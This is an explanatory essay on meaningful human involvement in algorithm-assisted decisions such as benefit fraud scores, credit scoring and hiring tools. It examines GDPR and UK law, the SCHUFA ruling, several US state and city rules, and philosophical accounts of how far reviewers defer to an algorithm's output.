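# Meaningful human control over algorithm-assisted decisions: how central the algorithm is and how far people defer to it

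## Why the human's part in a decision is put to a test

Public authorities, banks and employers often use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a loan or who is called for an interview. Usually a person still signs the decision. European data protection law treats the decision very differently depending on whether that person took a real part in it, and lawyers and ethicists have argued for decades about what counts as a real part.

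Suppose a benefits officer opens a claim for housing support. Next to the applicant's name is a fraud score of 91 out of 100, which a program has calculated from the applicant's records. The officer signs a refusal, and the letter goes out in her name. She may have read the bank statements, found undeclared income and refused for that reason, in which case she would have refused without the score too. Or she may have seen the 91 and signed. The applicant's letter and the signature in the authority's file are the same either way, so nobody can tell from them whether the officer or the program made the decision.

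The score in this example is an output, which is anything an algorithm gives its user, such as a score, a class like "high risk", a ranking, a recommendation, or a draft letter. The officer is the reviewer, the person who sees the output and takes or approves the decision. Her refusal is an algorithm-assisted decision, one that a person formally takes after seeing an output. *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (Oswald, 2018) uses the term for processes in which a human has to "approve or apply" a machine-learning program's output. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which helps custody officers at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, choose offenders for an out-of-court programme that helps with problems such as addiction.

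*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example of full automation: an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, with nobody reviewing the result. In data protection law, a solely automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement. The refusal of the benefits claim can therefore also count as solely automated, even though an officer signed it, if the signature was all she contributed.

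### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22A

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule to a French scandal over SAFARI, a plan to gather all the data the state held on each citizen under a single identifier. The legislators who responded were worried about more than the database. They had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though they conceded that human decisions are also fallible.

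Their law of January 1978 contained two bans of different strength. Where a court had to appraise someone's conduct, it could not base its decision on automated profiles of the person at all, even as an aid. Administrative and private decisions could draw on such profiles so long as the profile was not the only basis. (Morocco and Senegal later adopted the same special rule for courts.)

Only the weaker ban became European law. Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive (95/46/EC) gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested solely on automated evaluation of such things as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the European Commission's reasons from the drafting. In 1990 the Commission was concerned that people lose any influence over an institution that decides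 on the basis of their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it was also concerned that an official may give a machine's apparently "objective and incontrovertible" result "too much weight", "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

That second worry does not fit the rule well. An official who gives a result too much weight is still taking a decision, so the rule seems not to apply, because of the word "solely". The Commission did not want to exclude such cases. Its 1992 commentary objected to employers who use assessment software to rank job-seekers on a personality test alone, because "human judgement must have its place". It also suggested that a lender who receives an applicant's bad credit score should delay its answer until somebody had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

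Bygrave read "solely" in a relative sense. People write every program, so hardly any decision is automatic from end to end, and a strict reading would leave the rule with almost nothing to cover. On his reading, a decision is solely automated if no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome. This can be true even of a decision that formally belongs to a person, if neither that person nor anyone else actively assessed the result before it became official. The officer who saw the 91 and signed made a decision of this kind.

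The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the rule as Article 22. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a broader rule against profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's traits or likely behaviour) that produced significant effects based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. Under that wording, the officer's signature would have done much less to take the decision outside the rule, since a score can predominate in a decision that a human also considers. The final compromise kept only "solely".

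Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in only three situations: a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). Even then, safeguards are required. An organisation that puts a human into the process avoids these conditions and safeguards, because the decision is no longer "solely" automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes this as an incentive to design systems so that they fall outside Article 22.

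If any human involvement were enough, someone who cleared a queue of refusals by clicking "approve" would count. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out such rubber-stamping, in which a person approves outputs without considering whether they are right. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's data protection authorities then met, wrote in guidelines of 2017 that human involvement takes a decision outside the rule only if it is more than "just a token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Later definitions differ. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), on public benefits, stresses actual power to intercede. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. That standard is harder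 to meet, because an officer can have full authority and think carefully about every case without improving the decisions.

Some commentators on Article 22 object to testing the human's part at all. Djeffal reports a view that whoever signs a decision is accountable for it, even if their part was only formal. A signature does settle whom to blame, but this approach makes the officer answerable for a judgement that nobody made, and it leaves the claimant with neither a human judgement nor the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

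The United Kingdom put the word "meaningful" into its legislation on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The article does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister specify, by regulations that Parliament must approve, kinds of case that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

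The reform also changed the legal consequences of the test. Article 22B still bans, with exceptions, solely automated significant decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. It also rules out those that rely on one particular legal basis. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Shoosmiths infers that public bodies will no longer have a reason to add a human merely to escape the ban. They still have a smaller reason to add one, because the Article 22C duties to inform people, hear them and let them contest the outcome apply only to solely automated decisions.

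### A phrase from the weapons debate

Ethicists more often speak of "meaningful human control", a phrase that comes from arms control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. (Article 36 is a British organisation concerned with harm from weapons, and its name has nothing to do with data protection.) The British government was already giving assurances that its weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 added the word "meaningful" in response. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

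The operator with the button and the officer with the refusal letter are in much the same position, because the process requires a human act that may add nothing to the decision. In both debates, the word "meaningful" indicates that the act alone is not enough.

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observed that people were soon repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Writers such as Davidovic have extended the phrase to decisions about people, where the same doubt arises. One of her cases is a human who questions a reoffending score from a racially biased algorithm. Similarly, a council can control which fraud-scoring program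 it buys and where it sets the threshold, while nobody controls the decision to refuse a particular claim.

Meaningful human control is the broader, ethical standard, which requires that people direct what a system brings about and can answer for it. Meaningful human involvement is the legal standard, and it concerns a person's part in a decision before the decision takes effect. The two are closely related. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, for example, describes solely automated decisions as ones that "don't reflect real human control over the end result".

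### Before the decision or after it

Article 22C gives people a right to obtain "human intervention", which is review by a person after an automated decision, usually at the request of the one affected. This differs from human involvement, which happens while the decision is still open. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system uses a customer's profile to decide in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. A human looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The decision is still solely automated, because involvement must come before the bank applies the decision and while someone can still change it. Designing the system or typing in the data happens too early to count as involvement.

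British law on police data shows the distinction most clearly. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, a police force may withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision where, for instance, giving them would obstruct an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement "in the reconsideration". That involvement must be as meaningful as it would have been in the original decision, but it comes afterwards, when the decision may already have done harm.

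The timing of human review determines whether the authority or the housing claimant has to do the work. If an officer must consider the claim before refusing it, the authority has to check every case. If review comes only on request, the claimant must first find out that a program was responsible, then learn of the right to a review and use it, possibly with the rent overdue.

### Centrality and deference

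The officer's part in deciding the claim that scored 91 depends partly on how the authority has arranged the work. If her screen shows only the score and a draft refusal, or if office policy is to refuse every claim that scores above 90, most of the decision is made before she reviews the claim. Centrality is how much of the decision the process leaves to the algorithm's output, whatever the reviewer then does.

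The officer's part in the decision also depends on what she does with the score. Deference means adopting the output because the algorithm gave it, instead of judging the case oneself. An officer who reads the file and concludes that the claim is fraudulent has used her own judgement and has not deferred, even though her decision matches the output.

Centrality and deference often rise together, but they need not.

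| | Low deference | High deference |
|---|---|---|
| **Low centrality** | A manager gets a lateness flag from the clocking-in system, reads the attendance record, hears the employee and then decides whether to issue a warning. | A recruiter has references, interview notes and a software score that should count as one item among several. She invites the top scorers because the software put them on top. |
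| **High centrality** | A loan officer has little to go on except a credit score. She checks the entries behind it and will not act on it when she finds a mistake. | The benefits officer sees only a fraud score and a draft refusal, and signs because the score is high. |

The manager's case is a fuller version of one that the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, and few people would defend the benefits officer's. The recruiter and the loan officer show why an inspector should ask both how central the algorithm is and how far the reviewer defers to it. The recruiter would pass an inspection of the process alone, because her employer gave her plenty of other material to weigh. If the inspector looked only at the reviewer's conduct, the loan officer would pass, although someone with little except a score to review can catch little beyond errors in the score.

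Laws and scholars ask these two questions separately, and none of the laws and guidelines above combines them into a single test. The European Parliament's "predominantly" was about centrality, and so is the duty in Article 22A to consider the extent of profiling. In older British guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, the ICO told organisations to find the step that "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. The Commission's fear of "too much weight" was about deference. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers deference alone, as a question about knowledge. It defends human control without appealing to moral or political values, arguing that people can notice evidence that a system is mistaken or is working outside its domain.

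How central the algorithm is and how far people defer to it are both questions about the reviewer and the review process. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects to that focus. It accepts that a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence while the operator stays responsible for the final decision, but argues that the central question is also whether the person being judged "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" what others are deciding. Low centrality and low deference do not guarantee that room. An officer can weigh every document herself, without relying on the algorithm's score, and still send the claimant a refusal without reasons.

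## Centrality: how much of the decision the algorithm supplies

Centrality is a property of the decision process, so an inspector can learn a lot about it without watching anyone work. For the fraud score, the main evidence is the office manual, the software settings and a screenshot of what the officer sees, which are the same however careful the officer is.

An algorithm's output can be central to a decision in at least four ways. The most familiar is weight, as when an office gives a score a fixed number of points out of a hundred and bases the rest on the claimant's documents and interview. The second is timing. A score that determines which claims an officer opens settles some of them before she weighs any evidence, whereas a score she sees after writing down her own view can only prompt her to reconsider. The third is the default, which is what happens if the officer does nothing. If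 a draft refusal goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it, the algorithm decides every claim she does not reach. The fourth is how little else the officer sees. A score that officially counts for a tenth of the decision supplies almost all of it if the fields for the other nine tenths are blank.

An office can be strict about one of these and careless about another. Suppose a council lets the fraud score count for at most 20 of the 100 points used to decide a claim, but also tells officers not to open claims with a fraud score above 90. The cap doesn't help a claimant who scores 91, because no officer opens the claim.

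Lawmakers who want to regulate influential algorithms but not trivial ones have to define how central an algorithm must be before the law applies. Their definitions differ widely, so one law can cover a process that another does not.

### "Draws strongly": the SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders and other businesses predictions about people, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers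 made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender then "draws strongly" on the score.

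The judges considered three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. No one disputed the automation, since everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. For the effects, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that because the score played a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it was itself the decision.

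The court therefore did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application. The judges treated the calculation of the score, which involved no human, as the decision. Their reason was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Two companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. After the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

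The ruling is narrower than it may look. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The judges gave no percentage for "strongly", and an agency whose customers often lend to people with poor scores could reasonably argue that its scores are not decisions. The finding also covers only low scores. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a poor score but studies applicants with good scores at length, the score is central to its refusals and much less central to its decisions to lend.

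The phrase "in almost all cases" also describes a result that either centrality or deference can produce. The bank's computer may block every application below a certain score, or the staff may be free to lend to anyone but never lend to a low scorer because they trust SCHUFA. OQ is refused a loan either way, so the judges did not need to distinguish the two. A bank that wanted to give its staff a real part in the decision would need to distinguish them, because it would have to change its software settings in the first case and its staff's habits in the second.

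### How other laws word the threshold

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase by how an employer uses a tool's "simplified output", such as a score, tag or ranking. The phrase applies if the employer relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered", uses it as one of several criteria but gives it more weight "than any other criterion in the set", or uses it to "overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making". The city's page for the rule, *Automated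 Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), gives 5 July 2023 as the effective date.

The second alternative compares the score's weight with that of the heaviest other criterion, with odd results. A score that counts for 11 percent meets the test if nine other criteria share the remaining 89 percent equally, but one that counts for 45 percent fails it if an interview counts for 55. If an employer's recruiters consider everything "in the round", there are no weights to compare. It is hard to know how well the wording works in practice, because enforcement has been poor. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

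The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". They define "substantially replace" as using an output to decide "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. One reviewer who meets these conditions takes the tool outside the definition, however central its output is to the decision. The tool's sophistication does not matter either. The rules exempt calculators and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making, so a landlord's spreadsheet that rejects tenants by formula could be covered.

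The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions. When the agency dropped those words, members of the public objected that a bare minimum of human involvement would now be enough to escape the rules. Some added that businesses had already used this strategy against Local Law 144. (New York's rule does not exempt a tool because a human is involved, so businesses presumably claim that the human's opinion outweighs the score.) In *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency replied that its definition is a "clear performance-based standard" and that analysing an output includes spending the necessary time on it. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

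Colorado's law can cover a tool even if a human reviewer studies every file. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output "materially influences" a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trifling one) and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or constraining the choice. After an adverse outcome, people can ask for a human review to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

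Colorado's act exempts fraud-prevention technologies, so the housing claimant's score of 91 might fall outside it however central the score was. The act also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If the officer reads a one-page summary instead of a sixty-page file, the program that selected what to omit has shaped everything she knows about the claim, even if it never produced a score or a recommendation.

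The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains nearly the same phrase as Colorado's law but uses it to grant an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Act's sensitive areas, such as recruitment, is not classed as "high-risk" if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment can qualify, unless it profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by predicted performance does profile them, so it is high-risk even if the recruiter gives the ranking very little weight.

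Australia's wording is probably the widest of these. Amendments to its Privacy Act, passed in 2024 with a start date of December 2026, cover a computer program that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it, where the decision could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. Most screening scores seem to meet that description. A legislature can set a wide threshold when meeting it has few consequences, and here the organisation only has to describe such decisions, and the personal information used in them, in its privacy policy. Article 22 of the GDPR imposes a prohibition and uses the much narrower word "solely".

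### One recruiter under three laws

Suppose an employer gives each applicant up to 40 points for a software score, 35 for an interview and 25 for references. A trained recruiter studies all of it and may hire whomever she thinks best. The employer then lowers the maximum for the software score to 30 points and raises the maximum for the interview to 45.

| | Score 40, interview 35, references 25 | Score 30, interview 45, references 25 |
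|---|---|---|
| **New York City** | Covered, because the score has the largest weight | Not covered, unless the score overrules the rest |
| **California privacy rules** | Not covered, because the recruiter's part counts as human involvement | Not covered, for the same reason |
| **Colorado** | Covered, if the score affects who gets the job | Covered, on the same condition |

The employer can fall outside New York's law by shifting ten points of weight away from the algorithm's score. It can fall outside California's privacy rules by training the recruiter and giving her real authority, which at least changes how she works. Neither step would exempt the employer from Colorado's law.

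### "Solely" and "primarily" in SB 947

Even within California, two laws can classify one decision differently. The governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and from 1 July 2027 it applies to employers who use automated systems in discipline and dismissal. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on an output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. It must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision. It may not use an output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer has found inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

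A trained manager with full authority might study a software recommendation and the worker's file, then dismiss the worker mainly because of the recommendation. Because of her involvement, the software does not count as automated decision-making technology under the privacy rules. The duties to corroborate and to give notice under SB 947 still apply, because the employer relied primarily on an output. SB 947 expressly keeps businesses subject to the privacy rules, so one employer may have to apply both tests to the same dismissal.

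SB 947 defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", and its duty to corroborate is weaker than in an earlier draft. That draft would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The final act lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with data that the system itself collected or used. If warehouse software recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner recorded nothing for forty minutes each day, a manager who checks the scanner log will find the same gaps and confirm the recommendation. If the scanner was broken, she would learn that only from the packer or the repair records. The act allows her to consult such sources, and lists witness interviews and personnel files as examples, but does not require it.

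The act is stronger on the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met its duties. Workers seldom have access to the settings and manuals that would show how central the system was, so a rule that made them prove it would rarely help.

### Applicants whom nobody reads

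All these formulas are easiest to apply when one reviewer looks at one output and makes one decision. Many real processes have several stages, only some of them automated. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined such processes in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article about Article 22 of the GDPR. They noted that a process can include adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people who go through it. It may be unclear which stage is "the decision". An early automated step can rule out results that a human might have chosen later, and attention to the final step can distract from earlier ones. They doubted that courts and regulators would manage to interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases. The SCHUFA judges later treated the earlier stage as the decision, but only when the score it produces plays a determining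 role.

In recruitment, how much of the decision an algorithm supplies can depend heavily on the stage at which it is used. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for 10 posts. An algorithm cuts them to 100, and then people read those 100 carefully and choose 10. The employer can truthfully say that people chose everyone it hired, but the algorithm alone made 900 of the 990 rejections, or 91 percent, without anyone reading those applications.

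Each description is correct for a different group. The algorithm supplied the whole decision for the other 900 applicants, but it may play only a small part in what happens to those on the shortlist from then on, particularly if the readers never see its score. Because an average over the process would describe neither group, centrality in a process with several stages has to be worked out for each group of people, and separately for those who succeed and those who fail.

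New York's rule addresses this directly with the example of an employer that uses a tool to screen résumés early on but not to make the final hiring decision. That employer still needs a bias audit. The 900 also have a good argument under California's privacy rules, because nobody reviewed the output that excluded them.

The employer can reasonably defend the screening. At five minutes each, reading 1,000 applications takes 83 hours, and reading 100 takes a little over 8. Tired people skimming all 1,000 might well reject the wrong applicants more often than the algorithm does. This may justify the screening, but it doesn't lower the algorithm's centrality, which measures how much the algorithm decides, regardless of how well it does so.

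Suppose the employer now has people read 50 of the 900 at random, with power to put anyone back on the list. Centrality hardly changes, because 850 of the 990 rejections (86 percent) are still made without a person reading the application. But the sample lets the employer estimate how many people the algorithm wrongly excluded. If 2 of the 50 deserved a place on the shortlist, the best estimate is about 36 of the 900, though with so small a sample the true figure could be a handful or more than a hundred.

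### What the human's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact way to describe the human's place in a process. It uses the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points, ask an outside source, the oracle, a question, and continue with the answer. In the paper's version, the oracle is a human.

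Some of these questions make no difference, so Chiodo and colleagues define a "real query". A query is real if the program can take different paths after the answer and those paths do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A power to halt the process with no output does not count. They then distinguish three kinds of setup:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The human can let the program finish or stop it. In mathematical terms the program computes a total function, which has a fixed result for every input, and the human can at most prevent the result from appearing.
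- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, and the human's answer to it is the final output. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the program goes on computing between the answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or work with the driver throughout, from deciding where and when to travel through to choosing the number of stops.

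The benefits office could set up its fraud software in any of these ways. If the officer can only sign the refusal or hold it back, she is a trivial monitor. If she can also grant the claim, her choice is an endpoint action. With involved interaction, she could dispute a bank entry, have the program recalculate the score without it, and ask for another document before deciding. An officer who can grant claims but always signs the refusal is still in an endpoint setup, because the classification depends on what her decision could change and so describes centrality, not deference.

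Chiodo and colleagues argue that setups with more real queries have the greatest potential for safety and reliability. One reason is that each query reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, which splits one large black box into several smaller ones. They claim only potential, because more queries also give a human more chances to make mistakes or answer without thinking. They do not dismiss trivial monitoring, because the power to stop a process can be crucial for safety.

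The mathematical description can still differ from the practical situation, as they acknowledge. A program that asks a driver twenty yes-or-no questions could get the same result by presenting every combination of answers at the end, as one list of 1,048,576 options. Choosing from that list would be an endpoint action, even though answering the questions seems to involve the driver deeply and no driver could use the list. Establishing which setup an organisation has is harder still, because someone has to analyse the whole computation to show that a simpler description does not fit. A program can also ask for a human's answers and then ignore or even invert them.

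The classification also does not capture two of the ways an output can be central. An officer with the complete file and an officer with only a score are both in an endpoint setup if each can grant or refuse. The same is true of an officer who must write every decision from scratch and one who must cancel a prepared refusal. The recruitment process as a whole is also an endpoint action, because people make the final choice from the list of 100, but no answer they could give would change the result for the other 900 applicants. The test for a real query is most useful when an inspector applies it to one person at a time and asks whether any human could have changed that person's result.

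### Finding centrality in the documents

An inspector with the manual, the software settings and the screen designs can establish most of this by asking:

- How many cases end before a human opens the file, and how many of those are refusals?
- Which results can the reviewer bring about? Can she grant, refuse and amend, or only approve and pause?
- What happens to a case that she never reaches?
- What else does she see when the output appears, and does any of it come from a source other than the data behind the output?
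- Does she record her own view before she sees the output?
- What weight does the output have, and can a bad score sink an application whatever the other marks are?
- What must she do to depart from the output that she need not do to accept it?

Suppose a software-generated score counts for 30 of 100 points and the pass mark is 75. An applicant who gets no points from the software can reach at most 70, so a zero guarantees failure even though the score carries less than a third of the weight.

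The main objection to this method is that written weights, even accurate ones, can hide what happens in practice. Suppose an employer gives the interview 80 percent of the weight and the software score 20 percent. The interviewers mark nearly everyone between 70 and 75 out of 100, while the software's marks run from 10 to 90. After weighting, the interview separates most candidates by at most 4 points, while the software can separate them by as many as 16. The software therefore largely determines the ranking, although its official weight is a quarter of the interview's. The second alternative in New York's rule would not cover this case, because the interview has the larger weight on paper. To discover the software's influence, an inspector needs the marks from past cases as well as the manual.

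In other offices the rule that matters is unwritten. A team leader may have told officers not to touch any claim that scores above 90. That instruction is as much part of the process as the manual is, but only the staff can report it. Experienced officers may also have learned that a score is poor and give it far less weight than the manual does. Organisations also have an interest in how they describe themselves. An employer that admits to relying "primarily" on software takes on duties under SB 947, and one that can weight the interview a point above the score may avoid an audit in New York.

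Software logs are harder to stage for an inspector. They can show how many files officers opened, for how long, and how often someone with a high score still received the benefit. If officers refused 98 of the last 100 claims that scored above 90, the manual's description of the score as one factor among many is probably wrong. But the refusals could have happened because the screen offered no practical alternative, because the officers read the evidence and agreed with the score, or because they deferred to the score. The documents can confirm or exclude the first explanation. To tell the other two apart, researchers need evidence of what the officers would have decided without the score, which usually requires an experiment.

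## Deference: following the algorithm in place of one's own judgement

Two officers in the benefits office, Ines and Colin, each approved all 200 refusals that the fraud software drafted for them last month. Ines opened every file, compared the bank statements with the claim form and concluded each time that the claim should fail. Colin opened none of his files, yet he has the same 100 percent approval rate as Ines.

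Only Colin deferred, because he accepted each output because it came from the software and made no judgement of his own. If a fault swapped two claimants' scores, Ines would notice that a sound claim had a draft refusal and grant the claim, while Colin would sign the refusal. A perfect approval rate is still some evidence against Ines, since two careful judges of 200 difficult claims would normally disagree about a few. It is much weaker evidence if the office sends her only the clear cases.

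Deference is still possible after opening the file. Their colleague Ruth also reads everything, and in a dozen cases last month she thought the claimant was honest but signed the refusal anyway because the score was high. The software log shows twenty minutes of reading for each case, but she deferred as fully as Colin did.

Deference is easily confused with agreement, reliance and delegation. Agreement means only that the decision matches the output, and all three officers agreed with the software every time. Reliance is any use of the output, so an officer who uses the score to choose which bank statement to read first relies on it, even if she then makes up her own mind. Delegation means handing over the decision in advance. If a manager lets the software send out every refusal above 90 automatically, she has delegated those decisions, and there is no reviewer who could defer.

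Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, is one possible cause of deference. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions others: people may lack the time, context or skills to decide properly, or may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. These causes need different remedies, because someone who defers to protect herself may have checked the output thoroughly and believe it is wrong. People can also defer for a good reason, as most of us do when a pharmacist tells us the dose.

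### Evidence to weigh, or a replacement for one's own reasons

Philosophers debated deference to other people long before the question arose for software. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority is justified if people do better by following it than by following their own judgement, as measured by the reasons that already applied to them. The authority's directive then pre-empts their judgement, meaning that it replaces their own assessment of what to do instead of being one more consideration in it.

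One argument for letting the algorithm's score replace an officer's own reasons is that adding the two together can count the same fact twice. Suppose a fraud score of 91 already reflects a gap between a claimant's declared income and his bank statements. An officer who also treats the gap as a separate reason to refuse the claim gives it too much weight.

Benjamin Lange applies the idea to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He argues that a system can be an "artificial epistemic authority" if it is reliably better placed than its user to know about a subject. On the view he calls AI Preemptionism, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons for belief. On the rival "total evidence" view, the output is a weighty reason that the user combines with her own.

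Lange rejects AI Preemptionism on three grounds. First, the system may lack a fact that the user has, and its good record can lead her to assume that its output reflects that fact. Second, a human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when a question is beyond her expertise, but many systems produce wrong outputs that look exactly like right ones, so misplaced trust can last a long time. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no medical reasons for it, whereas she could usually reconstruct some of a human colleague's thinking.

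He therefore proposes that the user defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, as when an office applies a fraud score tested on employees to the self-employed.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A person or another system of comparable reliability disagrees.
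- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than the name "total evidence" suggests. Suppose an officer finds a claimant's account fairly convincing but has no new fact, no sign of bias and no second opinion. Weighing all the evidence would give her impression some influence, perhaps a small one. Under Lange's rule, she should follow the score and give her impression no weight unless it amounts to one of the four exceptions.

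The rule also works only for someone who can notice an exception. Colin can't, because he never opened the file containing the hospital letter that explains a claimant's missing payments. Ines will find the letter, but unless she knows which data the score uses, she can't tell whether the software has already allowed for it. Lange accepts that his account is demanding, since a system warrants default deference only if it has sustained accuracy, its reliability is continually checked and users have some way to detect the exceptions. He judged in 2025 that few systems met these conditions and that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation came closest. If a council's fraud software meets none of them, his account gives the council's officers no reason to defer to it, and their distrust is rational.

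### The argument from error rates

The best case for deferring is short enough to set out in full:

1. The algorithm errs less often than I do.
2. I cannot tell in which cases it errs.
3. So I should follow it every time.

Philosophers call this the track-record argument. Suppose the software is right about 90 of 100 claims and an officer working alone is right about 80. If their errors are independent of each other, the expected results are these:

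| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Officer wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The officer and the software disagree about 26 claims, and the software is right about 18 of them. The officer makes 10 mistakes if she always follows the software and 20 if she always follows her own view. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect 15, so a compromise that ignores the details of the case is worse than always deferring.

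An officer who knew only these averages and weighed her own opinion against the software's would also side with the software in all 26 disagreements. Weighing and pre-emption give different results only if she sometimes has grounds to be more confident than usual. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise, but the first also needs checking.

There is good evidence that people make many avoidable errors, and Xu and Dean (2023) cite several examples in *Decision-aid or Controller?*. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared doctors with a model that predicted heart attacks and found that the doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Rambachan found that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic mistakes when predicting whether defendants would fail to appear in court. Other researchers found that a local team's defeat or hot weather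 affected judges' decisions.

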